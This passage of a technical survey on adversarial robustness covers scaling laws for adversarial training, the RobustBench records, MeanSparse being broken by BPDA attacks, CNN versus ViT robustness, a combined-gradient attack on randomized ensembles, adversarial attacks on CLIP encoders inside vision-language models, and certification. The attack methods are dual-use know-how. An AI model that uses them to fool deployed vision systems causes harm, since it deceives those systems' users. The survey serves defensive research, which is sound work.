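and uses the copy as the final model. That is roughly an average over the last 200 steps, which smooths out late swings towards particular images. Softer labels work against memorising too. With label smoothing of 0.1 and ten classes, the target for the correct class is 0.91 instead of 1. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, cite evidence that all-or-nothing labels often lead to robust overfitting. But nothing has helped as much as more images.

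### Images from generators

RobustBench lists seven versions of WideResNet-70-16, a large convolutional network. The five below differ in their extra training data and some training details.

| Extra training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real images from outside CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
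| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million generated | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The generated images come mostly from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture in a series of steps. These images help even though a generator trained on CIFAR-10 learns from only the same 50,000 images as the classifier. The generator can combine what it has learned about cats, for example, into millions of new cat pictures. The classifier then rarely trains on the same image twice, so memorising regions no longer helps.

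Image quality matters as well as quantity, since the 50 million images used in 2023 improved robustness more than the 100 million used in 2021. But the training recipe had also changed in other ways by then, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from better images, though a more systematic study could measure it.

### How far scaling can go

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, covering more than 230 combinations of network and dataset. They used eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights, and between 5 million and 100 million generated images. They made the images with seven generator settings and measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a separate network computes from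 generated and real images, and is 0 when the statistics match. One diffusion model scored 35.54 when it made each image in 5 steps and 1.82 with 20 steps, and the best generator scored 1.65.

They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images. With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training images, it comes to

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16.

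The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third doesn't shrink with either, so image quality alone determines the formula's minimum. The formula also predicted results for two generator settings that weren't used to fit it.

A second fit, a straight line, converts loss into robust accuracy: 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. (This is accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to come out about a point above AutoAttack.) Together the two fits give the limit for an unlimited network with unlimited images:

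| Image quality (FID) | Loss floor | Highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6.79 | 0.67 | 76% |
| 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
| 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

The plateau near 90% therefore assumes perfect generated images. With the best generator in the study, the same arithmetic stops at 84%.

According to the formula, the previous record-holder, the 70.69% network, was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size on more images, with the same amount of computation, and got 71.59% robust accuracy. With more computation, they trained a network with 366 million weights on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million distinct generated images plus CIFAR-10 itself. It reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Another network, trained only on generated images, each used once, reached 71.7% robust accuracy. This is the best evidence that generated images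 can replace real ones in training, at least when a good generator has already been trained on the real ones.

Scaling up adversarial training much further looks impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human robustness would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Training their record network took a little over 10²¹. The exponent is very uncertain because the loss is near its floor at that scale, where a tiny error in estimating the floor greatly changes the computation required. By their formula, halving the loss that scaling can still remove takes more than 350 times as much computation. Even with perfect training images, predicted accuracy rises only from about 86% at 10²⁵ operations to 89% at 10³⁰. The estimate also assumes today's methods, and a more efficient training algorithm would change it.

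### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

The plateau may be below 100% because some attacked images really have changed class. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their group and the language model GPT-4 label the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had caused their best network to misclassify.

The three people got about 64% of these images right on average, about 25 points lower than on the same images before the attack. If they had got all of the other 7,371 right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

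The team counted an image as still valid if two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. The "10%" usually quoted from this study is instead the average human error on all 10,000 images. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the labellers made the same mistake as the network. For example, the attack had turned a horse into a fairly clear dog.

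The study was small, and its labellers knew its purpose. They also got roughly a tenth of the 2,629 images wrong before any attack, which accounts for about 3 of the 9.5 points of human error. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and some are unclear even without an attack. The close match between the human accuracy of 90.46% and the predicted plateau doesn't prove much, because a second version of the scaling formula, which fits the poorest images better, has a floor of 0.52, which implies a plateau of 87%.

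Still, the basic finding is hard to dispute, because anyone can look at the pictures. Changes within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 are supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged, but for some images they don't. If a picture of a horse has been altered to look like a dog, a perfect classifier would answer "dog" and be marked wrong. A requirement of, say, 95% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would reward networks for giving wrong answers on such images.

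Invalid images account for only about 7 of the 26.3 points that the record network loses. The other 19 or so come from images that people can still recognise.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the invalid images, which raises their network's score to 79.49%. That score isn't comparable with other networks' scores, because they found the invalid images by attacking their own network, and attacking a different network would make different images invalid. A dropped image may also have another adversarial example within the budget that people can recognise, and dropping the image hides that failure too. It would be fairer to use a smaller budget or to have people check the attacked images for each model, though checking is slow. Training may have the same problem. The team shows a horse that a 10-step training attack made look halfway to a dog, and the network would still have been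 trained to label it a horse.

The benchmark has stayed as it was. RobustBench still lists the network at 73.71%, with every image and every original label included.

### The current records

For a while, the CIFAR-10 record seemed to be 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, with 93.60% clean accuracy. That result came from adding MeanSparse to the 73.71% network. MeanSparse takes a network after adversarial training and replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself, to try to remove small perturbations. *VanillaBench* still reported the 75.28% figure in July 2026.

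But setting values to their average masks the gradient, much as rounding does. RobustBench now reports an attack that uses BPDA to get past this step. The attack lowers the scores of all three CIFAR networks in the rankings that use MeanSparse, each to below the score of the network MeanSparse was meant to improve.

| Network and dataset | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, BPDA attack |
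|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, and no stronger attack listed on RobustBench has lowered it. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, a newer attack lowered the leader's accuracy by 0.01 points. RobustBench's warning column did not flag the MeanSparse entries, so the problem with them shows only in the lowest-accuracy column.

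An older entry's apparent gain also disappeared under further testing. It added a different kind of layer to a network with 66.56% robust accuracy and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Its score fell to 64.20%, below the original network's, when testers attacked it with adversarial examples built on the original network. Gonçalves and colleagues' own add-on, from June 2026, may be a milder case. It raises a small network's accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only 3 under AutoAttack, to 47.28%. The lasting gains have come from training on more and better images with more computation.

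On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, a MeanSparse model again ranks first, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy according to *VanillaBench*. The robust figure comes from AutoAttack and is best read as an upper bound, since the CIFAR results suggest that BPDA could well lower it. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a large transformer, trained on the billion-image collection DataComp-1B, that beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points. That would put it at roughly 70% robust accuracy, higher than the MeanSparse model.

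Progress on the rankings has otherwise stopped. *VanillaBench* notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

### A working recipe and its cost

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues used these settings, most of which they took over from the previous record:

- *Attack:* 10 steps of PGD with a step size of 2/255, from a random start. The steps add up to 20/255, enough to cross the whole allowed region.
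- *Loss:* TRADES with β = 5, and label smoothing of 0.1.
- *Weights:* a running average with a decay of 0.995, as in the formula above.
- *Data:* one real image for every seven generated ones.
- *Optimiser:* stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. The learning rate peaks at 0.3 for up to 10 million images, 0.2 for up to 200 million and 0.1 for 300 million, and then falls along a cosine curve. Batches hold 1,024 images for the smaller datasets and 2,048 for those above 10 million.

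A developer with only the original 50,000 images should add early stopping.

Each training step in the recipe takes about nine times as much compute as a normal one. A normal step takes about as much as 3 forward passes (runs of the network on a batch), 1 to run the network and 2 to compute the gradient for the weights. The recipe's ten attack steps take the equivalent of 20 passes, because each runs the network and computes a gradient for the pixels. Computing the clean output that the attack compares against takes 1 more, and the TRADES loss and its gradient take 6, for a total of 27. By the same count, one-step training with plain cross-entropy takes 5, less than twice as much as a normal step.

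The computation needed for training also depends on the size of the network, and generated images can make a small network more robust. The best ResNet-18 on RobustBench trained without extra data scores 52.48%. A closely related network of the same size scored 56.66% with a million generated images and 58.50% with 100 million. The 58.50% is higher than the score of the WideResNet-70-16 in the earlier table that was trained without generated images. If a model has to use little computation after training, its developer can also choose a smaller network and train it for longer. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the ideal network size adds only about 10% to the training computation for the same expected loss.

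## Convolutional networks and transformers compared

The WideResNets that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 are convolutional. For ImageNet-sized photographs, a developer can also choose a vision transformer (ViT). Well-trained convolutional networks and ViTs of similar size have usually differed by only a point or two in robust accuracy at 4/255. A good training recipe adds more than ten points, so the developer should choose the recipe before the architecture.

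### How a local change spreads

The pattern detectors in a convolutional layer often cover only 3 by 3 positions. A change to one pixel therefore affects a 3-by-3 area after one such layer and a 5-by-5 area after two, and it reaches distant parts of the image only in deeper layers. A typical ViT cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Its attention layers update each patch with a weighted mix of all the patches, so a change to one patch can affect the other 195 in the first layer.

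This difference in how fast a perturbation spreads hardly matters for small changes to a whole image. An ℓ∞ attacker can alter every pixel, so every neighbourhood and every patch already contains part of the perturbation.

Either architecture could be more robust to a visible patch, such as a sticker. Convolution confines the patch's influence in the early layers, but most convolutional networks average over all positions at the end, and one very strong response can still change that average enough to change the answer. In a transformer, attention can spread the patch's influence across the image from the first layer, or it can give the patch little weight.

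### The early claim for transformers

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) concluded that ViTs are more robust than convolutional networks. They ran AutoAttack on publicly available ImageNet models that had not been adversarially trained. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, a small ViT kept 48.1% accuracy, while a version of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, kept 13.2%.

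That budget is about a sixteenth of 4/255. It is only a quarter of one brightness step, so saving the altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the perturbation. At a budget of 0.01, still below 4/255, every model scored 0.0% or 0.1%.

The models also differed in size and training. The ViT had about twice as many weights as the ResNet, and its developers had first trained it on a collection of 14 million images. Shao and colleagues defended using models that their developers had tuned separately, because training every model the same way could favour one kind. But training made a large difference in their own results. Two ViTs of the same design scored 39.8% and 59.8% at the smallest budget. The better one was trained without the larger image collection, using a method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Swin-S, a transformer that restricts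 attention to local windows, scored only 7.9%, less than a small ResNet-18.

The part of the early claim that has held up better is that convolutional networks depend more on fine detail than transformers do. Shao and colleagues filtered the perturbations to keep only fine detail (high frequencies) or only broad patterns (low frequencies). With fine detail alone, raising the perturbation budget from 0.001 to 0.01 cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 47.7% to 3.3%, and a ViT's from 66.3% to 33.4%. With broad patterns alone, both lost about 16 points. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) filtered the images instead and found the same difference. However, an attacker can adapt to it. According to *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), the damaging part of a perturbation lies in middle and high frequencies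 for convolutional networks, and in low and middle ones for ViTs.

### The controlled comparison

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, and the two models reached nearly the same clean accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%. Under attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.001, DeiT-S led by only about four points, 22.1% to 17.8%, and at 4/255 both models scored zero.

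The team then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255, using a one-step attack. At first the transformer still led by nine points. But the two networks used different activation functions, which are applied to each neuron's output. The ResNet used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a sharp corner at zero, while the transformer used a smooth curve called GELU. Replacing the ResNet's ReLU with GELU removed the gap.

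| Network | Activation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 35.5% |

Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to smoother gradients, which make adversarial training work better. The two networks' training recipes weren't identical, because neither network trained well with the other's. The transformer's optimiser made the ResNet's adversarial training collapse, and the ResNet's recipe lowered the transformer's accuracy under PGD by 8.4 points. The experiment shows that a ResNet can match a transformer when each has a recipe that suits it. It covers only one pair of small networks, but later experiments on larger ones gave similar results.

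#### Visible patches

*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) lists printed patches and stickers among the most common physical attacks on vision models. Bai and colleagues tested the normally trained networks with four textured patches that together covered up to 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and the ResNet-50 only 19.7%, which appears to show a clear advantage for attention.

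Most of that difference also came from training. DeiT-S was trained on heavily altered images, including some made with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. A ResNet-50 trained with CutMix kept 49.1%. Adding RandAugment, which applies random distortions, raised that to 52.4%, above the transformer. With ten patches, the ResNet still led by 5.6 points. For a developer worried about stickers, CutMix is therefore worth trying before changing architecture, especially as it didn't reduce the ResNet's clean accuracy.

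Bai and colleagues tried only one kind of patch attack, though, and the networks' ranking might differ under a patch attack built to exploit attention. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) cites earlier comparisons in which the ranking of ViTs and ResNets depended on the threat model.

### Attacks that don't transfer well

Adversarial examples built on convolutional networks often fail on transformers, and vice versa. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) measured this on normally trained ImageNet models at a perturbation budget of 0.062, about four times the usual one. The figures are the share of examples that fooled the target model.

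| Examples built on | Target: ViT-L/16 | Target: ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.1% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.8% | 86.7% |

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports even less transfer for one pair of large models. PGD examples built on a ViT lowered a ResNet's accuracy from 80.0% on clean images to 79.1%, and the reverse attack lowered the ViT's by half a point. When examples do transfer, those built on ViTs usually transfer better, as the table shows. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found the same with black-box attacks. Shao and colleagues suggest that perturbations built on a ViT depend less on fine patterns that only one network responds to.

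Both families remain vulnerable even though adversarial examples transfer poorly between them. White-box attacks don't need transfer, and one of them, APGD, reduced every model that Mahmood and colleagues tested to 0% accuracy. A black-box attacker can build examples on substitute models from both families. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) adds that adversarially trained models, which anyone can download, make better substitutes.

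A defender might gain some robustness by sending each image to either a ViT or a convolutional network, chosen at random with equal probability. In tests by Mahmood and colleagues, adversarial examples built on the ViT fooled it every time and fooled the convolutional network 26.3% of the time. Such examples would fool the combined system about 63% of the time, which seems to leave it with about 37% robust accuracy.

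But this calculation assumes that the attacker looks at only one of the models. Mahmood and colleagues designed an attack that follows both gradients at once:

x ← x + η · sign( α∇L_conv + β · φ ⊙ ∇L_ViT ),

where η is the step size, α and β are weights the attacker chooses, φ is a map of where the ViT's attention falls, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. It succeeded on 74.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 91.8% of ImageNet images.

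The pair did resist black-box attacks better than single models. Robust accuracy rose by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 on ImageNet against an attack that uses only predicted labels and makes up to 10,000 queries per image. Some of this gain may come from the random choice rather than the mix of architectures, since gradient-free attacks do badly against any randomised defence. A fairer test would repeat each query and take the majority answer.

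### Robust ImageNet models today

Singh and colleagues trained both families adversarially on ImageNet at 4/255. Their convolutional network was ConvNeXt, a modernised ResNet that borrows features from transformers, including GELU. They also replaced the stem, the first stage of the network, with a convolutional one. The standard stem in a ViT or ConvNeXt cuts the image into separate patches, whereas a convolutional stem shrinks it gradually through a few layers of overlapping 3-by-3 filters, which add very few weights.

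The table gives accuracies in per cent under AutoAttack, with an ℓ2 budget of 2 and an ℓ1 budget of 75. None of the networks was trained against either norm.

| Network | Weights | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 22M | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 23M | 72.6 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29M | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 29M | 72.7 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
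| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 87M | 76.3 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 89M | 75.9 | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 |
| Swin-B | 88M | 76.2 | 56.2 | 47.9 | 23.9 |

With convolutional stems, ConvNeXt leads the ViT by about 1.4 points at both sizes under ℓ∞. This lead is about as small as the sampling error in each score, which is plus or minus 1.4 points for a test on 5,000 images. Under the norms the networks hadn't trained against, the larger ViT leads by seven to nine points. Singh and colleagues conclude there is "no clear winner".

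The training recipe had a much larger effect than the choice between the two architectures. Singh and colleagues started from a normally trained network instead of random weights, used heavy image alterations, and trained for 300 epochs instead of 50. Together these steps raised ViT-S with the new stem from 34.4% to 48.1%, and ConvNeXt-T from 37.6% to 49.5%. An older recipe, from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), brought a standard ConvNeXt-T to 44.4%, about four points less than the same network in the table.

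The benefit of the stem is surprising, because Shao and colleagues had found that putting convolutional layers in front of a normally trained ViT made it less robust. Perhaps these layers pick up fine detail that attacks can easily change, and adversarial training teaches the network to ignore it. Singh and colleagues do not explain why the stem helps so much against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

Patch size also affects robustness. In *Defense That Attacks*, an adversarially trained ViT-Base had 68.3% clean accuracy with 16-pixel patches and 59.3% with 32-pixel patches. The smaller patches also made it about ten points more accurate under the mildest PGD attack. A ViT-Large with more than three times the weights gained only two points over ViT-Base under that attack and did slightly worse at larger attack budgets. Testing at a higher resolution raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy under attack from 56.1% to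 57.3% without retraining, even though it gives the attacker more pixels to change.

Both families remain near the top of the rankings. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), seven of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench in February 2025 were ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L, their smaller versions or models built on them. The highest-scoring model is a transformer, the ViT-g/14 trained on a billion images in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. It has 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255. Measuring how much the architecture contributed would require a convolutional network trained on the same images.

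ConvNeXt with a convolutional stem is the sensible default for a developer training on ImageNet alone, because its small versions are easier to train than ViTs. A ViT with the same stem is better if attackers may use changes outside the ℓ∞ budget. For developers with enough compute to run a very large model, the published ViT-g/14 is a better starting point.

### Image encoders inside vision-language models

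A vision-language model answers questions about images. It usually has an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which processes them alongside the user's text. The encoder is often CLIP, which OpenAI trained to place an image near its caption in a shared space. CLIP can also perform zero-shot classification, which means classifying images without further training, by picking the class whose written description lies closest to the image.

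Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that the language model inherits the encoder's weaknesses because it receives the encoder's output. Of the 65 works they catalogued in detail, 58 involve images or video. Keeping the full system secret may not protect it much. Gupta and Passerone describe a study in which targeted examples built on CLIP often worked on larger vision-language models too.

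Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Double Visual Defense* that attacks of size 4/255 reduce CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 0%. There are two main ways to make CLIP more robust. The one that takes less compute is to fine-tune the pretrained encoder on attacked ImageNet images. TeCoA does this using the class names, while FARE uses no labels and keeps the encoder's output for attacked images close to CLIP's original output. The other way is to train the encoder from scratch on attacked images and their captions, which Wang and colleagues did with about a billion image-caption pairs to produce ΔCLIP.

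| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | ObjectNet, clean | ObjectNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 71.7% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 39.6% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 43.9% | 9.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 42.9% |

ObjectNet, a separate set of object photographs, is a fairer test than ImageNet, which TeCoA and FARE had already trained on. Both lose much of CLIP's general ability on ObjectNet. But ΔCLIP is also a larger network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

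#### Training at scale against plug-in repairs

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, June 2026) makes a better-matched comparison by putting different encoders into LLaVA, an open vision-language model. FARE and a similar method, Sim-CLIP, produce plug-in encoders, which stay close enough to CLIP to replace it in a finished model. The study mainly compared these with an encoder of the same size that had been trained on attacked images and captions at web scale, with LLaVA trained around it.

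The table shows average scores on clean images and under a strong multi-stage attack at 8/255. Caption scores use CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. Question scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0 |
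| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| Adversarially trained on captions at scale | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| The same, with LLaVA also adversarially trained | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

Under attack, the encoder trained at scale beat FARE by about 28 points on captions and 11.7 on questions, and it also did better on clean images. The attack still more than halved its caption score. Besides scale, caption training seems to matter. The ViT-g/14 that leads on ImageNet is larger, but its training ended with a round on ImageNet, and it scored only 34.4 on captions for attacked images. A robust ImageNet classifier is therefore not necessarily the best encoder for a vision-language model.

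Architecture also mattered little in zero-shot classification under attack. Malik and colleagues tested this using a linear map from the outputs of several robust encoders to CLIP's embedding space. The ResNet, ConvNeXt and ViT adversarially trained on ImageNet alone all did much worse than the encoders trained at scale.

Adversarial training of the whole system works only if the encoder is already robust. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, it cut LLaVA's clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the strong attack was zero. This is probably because the training adjusts the language model and the layer connecting it to the encoder, but not the encoder itself, so the language model has to learn from outputs that the attack has already distorted. Unfreezing a robust encoder during this stage lowered the attacked caption score from 43.5 to 35.1.

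To defend ordinary CLIP without retraining it, Malik and colleagues tested adding random noise to each input image. This raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean images. It still worked when the attacker averaged over random noise, but not against a fully adaptive white-box attacker, so they recommend it only against black-box attacks.

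## Proving that small changes cannot alter a prediction

Robust accuracy measured by attacks can only fall as attacks improve. A certificate removes that uncertainty for a single input by proving that the model gives the same answer for every change up to a stated size, called the certified radius. In their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable but doesn't show that it is correct. A model can have a large certified radius around an image that it confidently misclassifies.

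Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because a proof method can fail to certify a robust input. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 65.08% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack. The network's true robust accuracy on those images lies between the two figures, so a stronger attack could lower the AutoAttack figure by at most 3.31 points.

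For most networks the two bounds are much further apart. The same team's adversarially trained network kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, but their software couldn't prove it robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Its certified accuracy is therefore close to zero, although it is probably the more robust of the two networks.

### Randomized smoothing

The certification method that scales most easily treats the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier f into a "smoothed" classifier that answers by majority vote:

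1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every value in each copy.
2. Run f on each copy. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class with the most votes.
3. From the vote counts, compute a lower bound p_A on the winning class's true share of the vote and an upper bound p_B on the share of any other class.
4. Read off the ℓ2 radius within which the answer cannot change:

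R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 means that 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

Of all classifiers with those vote shares, the easiest to fool is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, that boundary is 1.28σ from the image, or 0.64. Moving the image by 0.64 puts its centre on the boundary and splits the vote evenly, while any shorter move leaves the correct class ahead. All other classifiers with the same shares do at least as well. The proof requires no assumptions about f, so f can be a network of any size.

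Nobody can compute the true vote shares exactly, so the guarantee is statistical. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to bound its share, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes go to one class, the lower bound on its share is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks only to 0.63. With 1,000 copies and the same 90% share, the radius would be about 0.56. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 certifies a radius of no more than about 3.8σ. At a 0.1% error rate, a tester who certifies 10,000 images should allow for about ten false certificates.

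Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10, using an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Prediction alone needs far fewer copies of the image. With 100 copies, prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier declined to answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by pushing an image towards an even vote, which makes the classifier abstain but not give a wrong answer.

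The base classifier has to recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Their best ImageNet results for each radius were:

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 |

#### Why smoothing is weak under ℓ∞

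An ℓ∞ attacker who changes all n values by e produces an ℓ2 change of e√n. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.64 therefore covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.64/√3,072 ≈ 0.0116, or about 3/255. The usual budget of 8/255 needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and with σ = 0.5 the correct class would have to win about 99.975% of the vote to reach it. On ImageNet, the usual budget of 4/255 needs a radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table.

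A better formula can't close this gap, because Cohen and colleagues prove that for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same vote shares gets the altered image wrong. Certifying a larger radius requires more information about f or a different kind of noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes both noise distributions that certify regions of other shapes and a series of negative results about smoothing.

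#### Removing the noise first

Training a classifier on noisy images lowers its accuracy, and a developer may not want to retrain a good one. The developer can instead add the noise as before, use a diffusion model to clean each copy, and give the cleaned copies to an ordinary classifier. The certificate stays valid because the theorem holds for any f, including the denoiser and classifier combined.

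Diffusion purification, the defence that lost its apparent robustness under better attacks, uses the same components. But the certificate here comes from counting votes under known noise, so it doesn't depend on whether an attacker can compute gradients through the denoiser. Running the denoiser on every noisy copy does add computation. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) proposes a certificate that is 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion-based methods, but those methods still certify more images on ImageNet.

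### Following a whole box of inputs through the network

The other main approach analyzes the network's internal computations and directly handles ℓ∞ limits on input changes. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value that hold for every allowed change.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows how it works. Each neuron applies the ReLU activation function:

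h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), score = h₂ − h₁ − 0.58.

A positive score means the correct class. At the input (0.5, 0.4) the score is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.58 = 0.22. With a budget of 0.1, the intervals are:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0.3 |
| h₂ | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Score | 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.58 = −0.18 | 1.1 − 0 − 0.58 = 0.52 |

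The lowest score, −0.18, is negative, so IBP can't certify this input. But no input produces that score, because it would require both the lowest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.4, and the highest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.6. IBP doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same pixel, and in a deep network such errors grow with every layer.

#### Tighter bounds

Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared inputs. Between −0.1 and 0.3, the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so h₁ ≤ 0.75(x₁ − x₂ + 0.1). Putting this into the score gives

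score ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.655,

which is lowest at (0.4, 0.3), where it equals −0.03. This is much closer to the truth than −0.18, but still not a proof.

Branch and bound completes the proof by splitting the problem in two at the bend in h₁. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ is exactly x₁ − x₂, and the score is 2x₂ − 0.58, which is at least 0.02. If x₁ < x₂, then h₁ is zero, and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.58, which is at least 0.12. The score is positive in both cases, so no change of up to 0.1 can alter the prediction.

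One split was enough here because only one neuron could be on either side of its bend. With k such neurons there may be 2ᵏ cases, which is more than a billion for k = 30. A method is called complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

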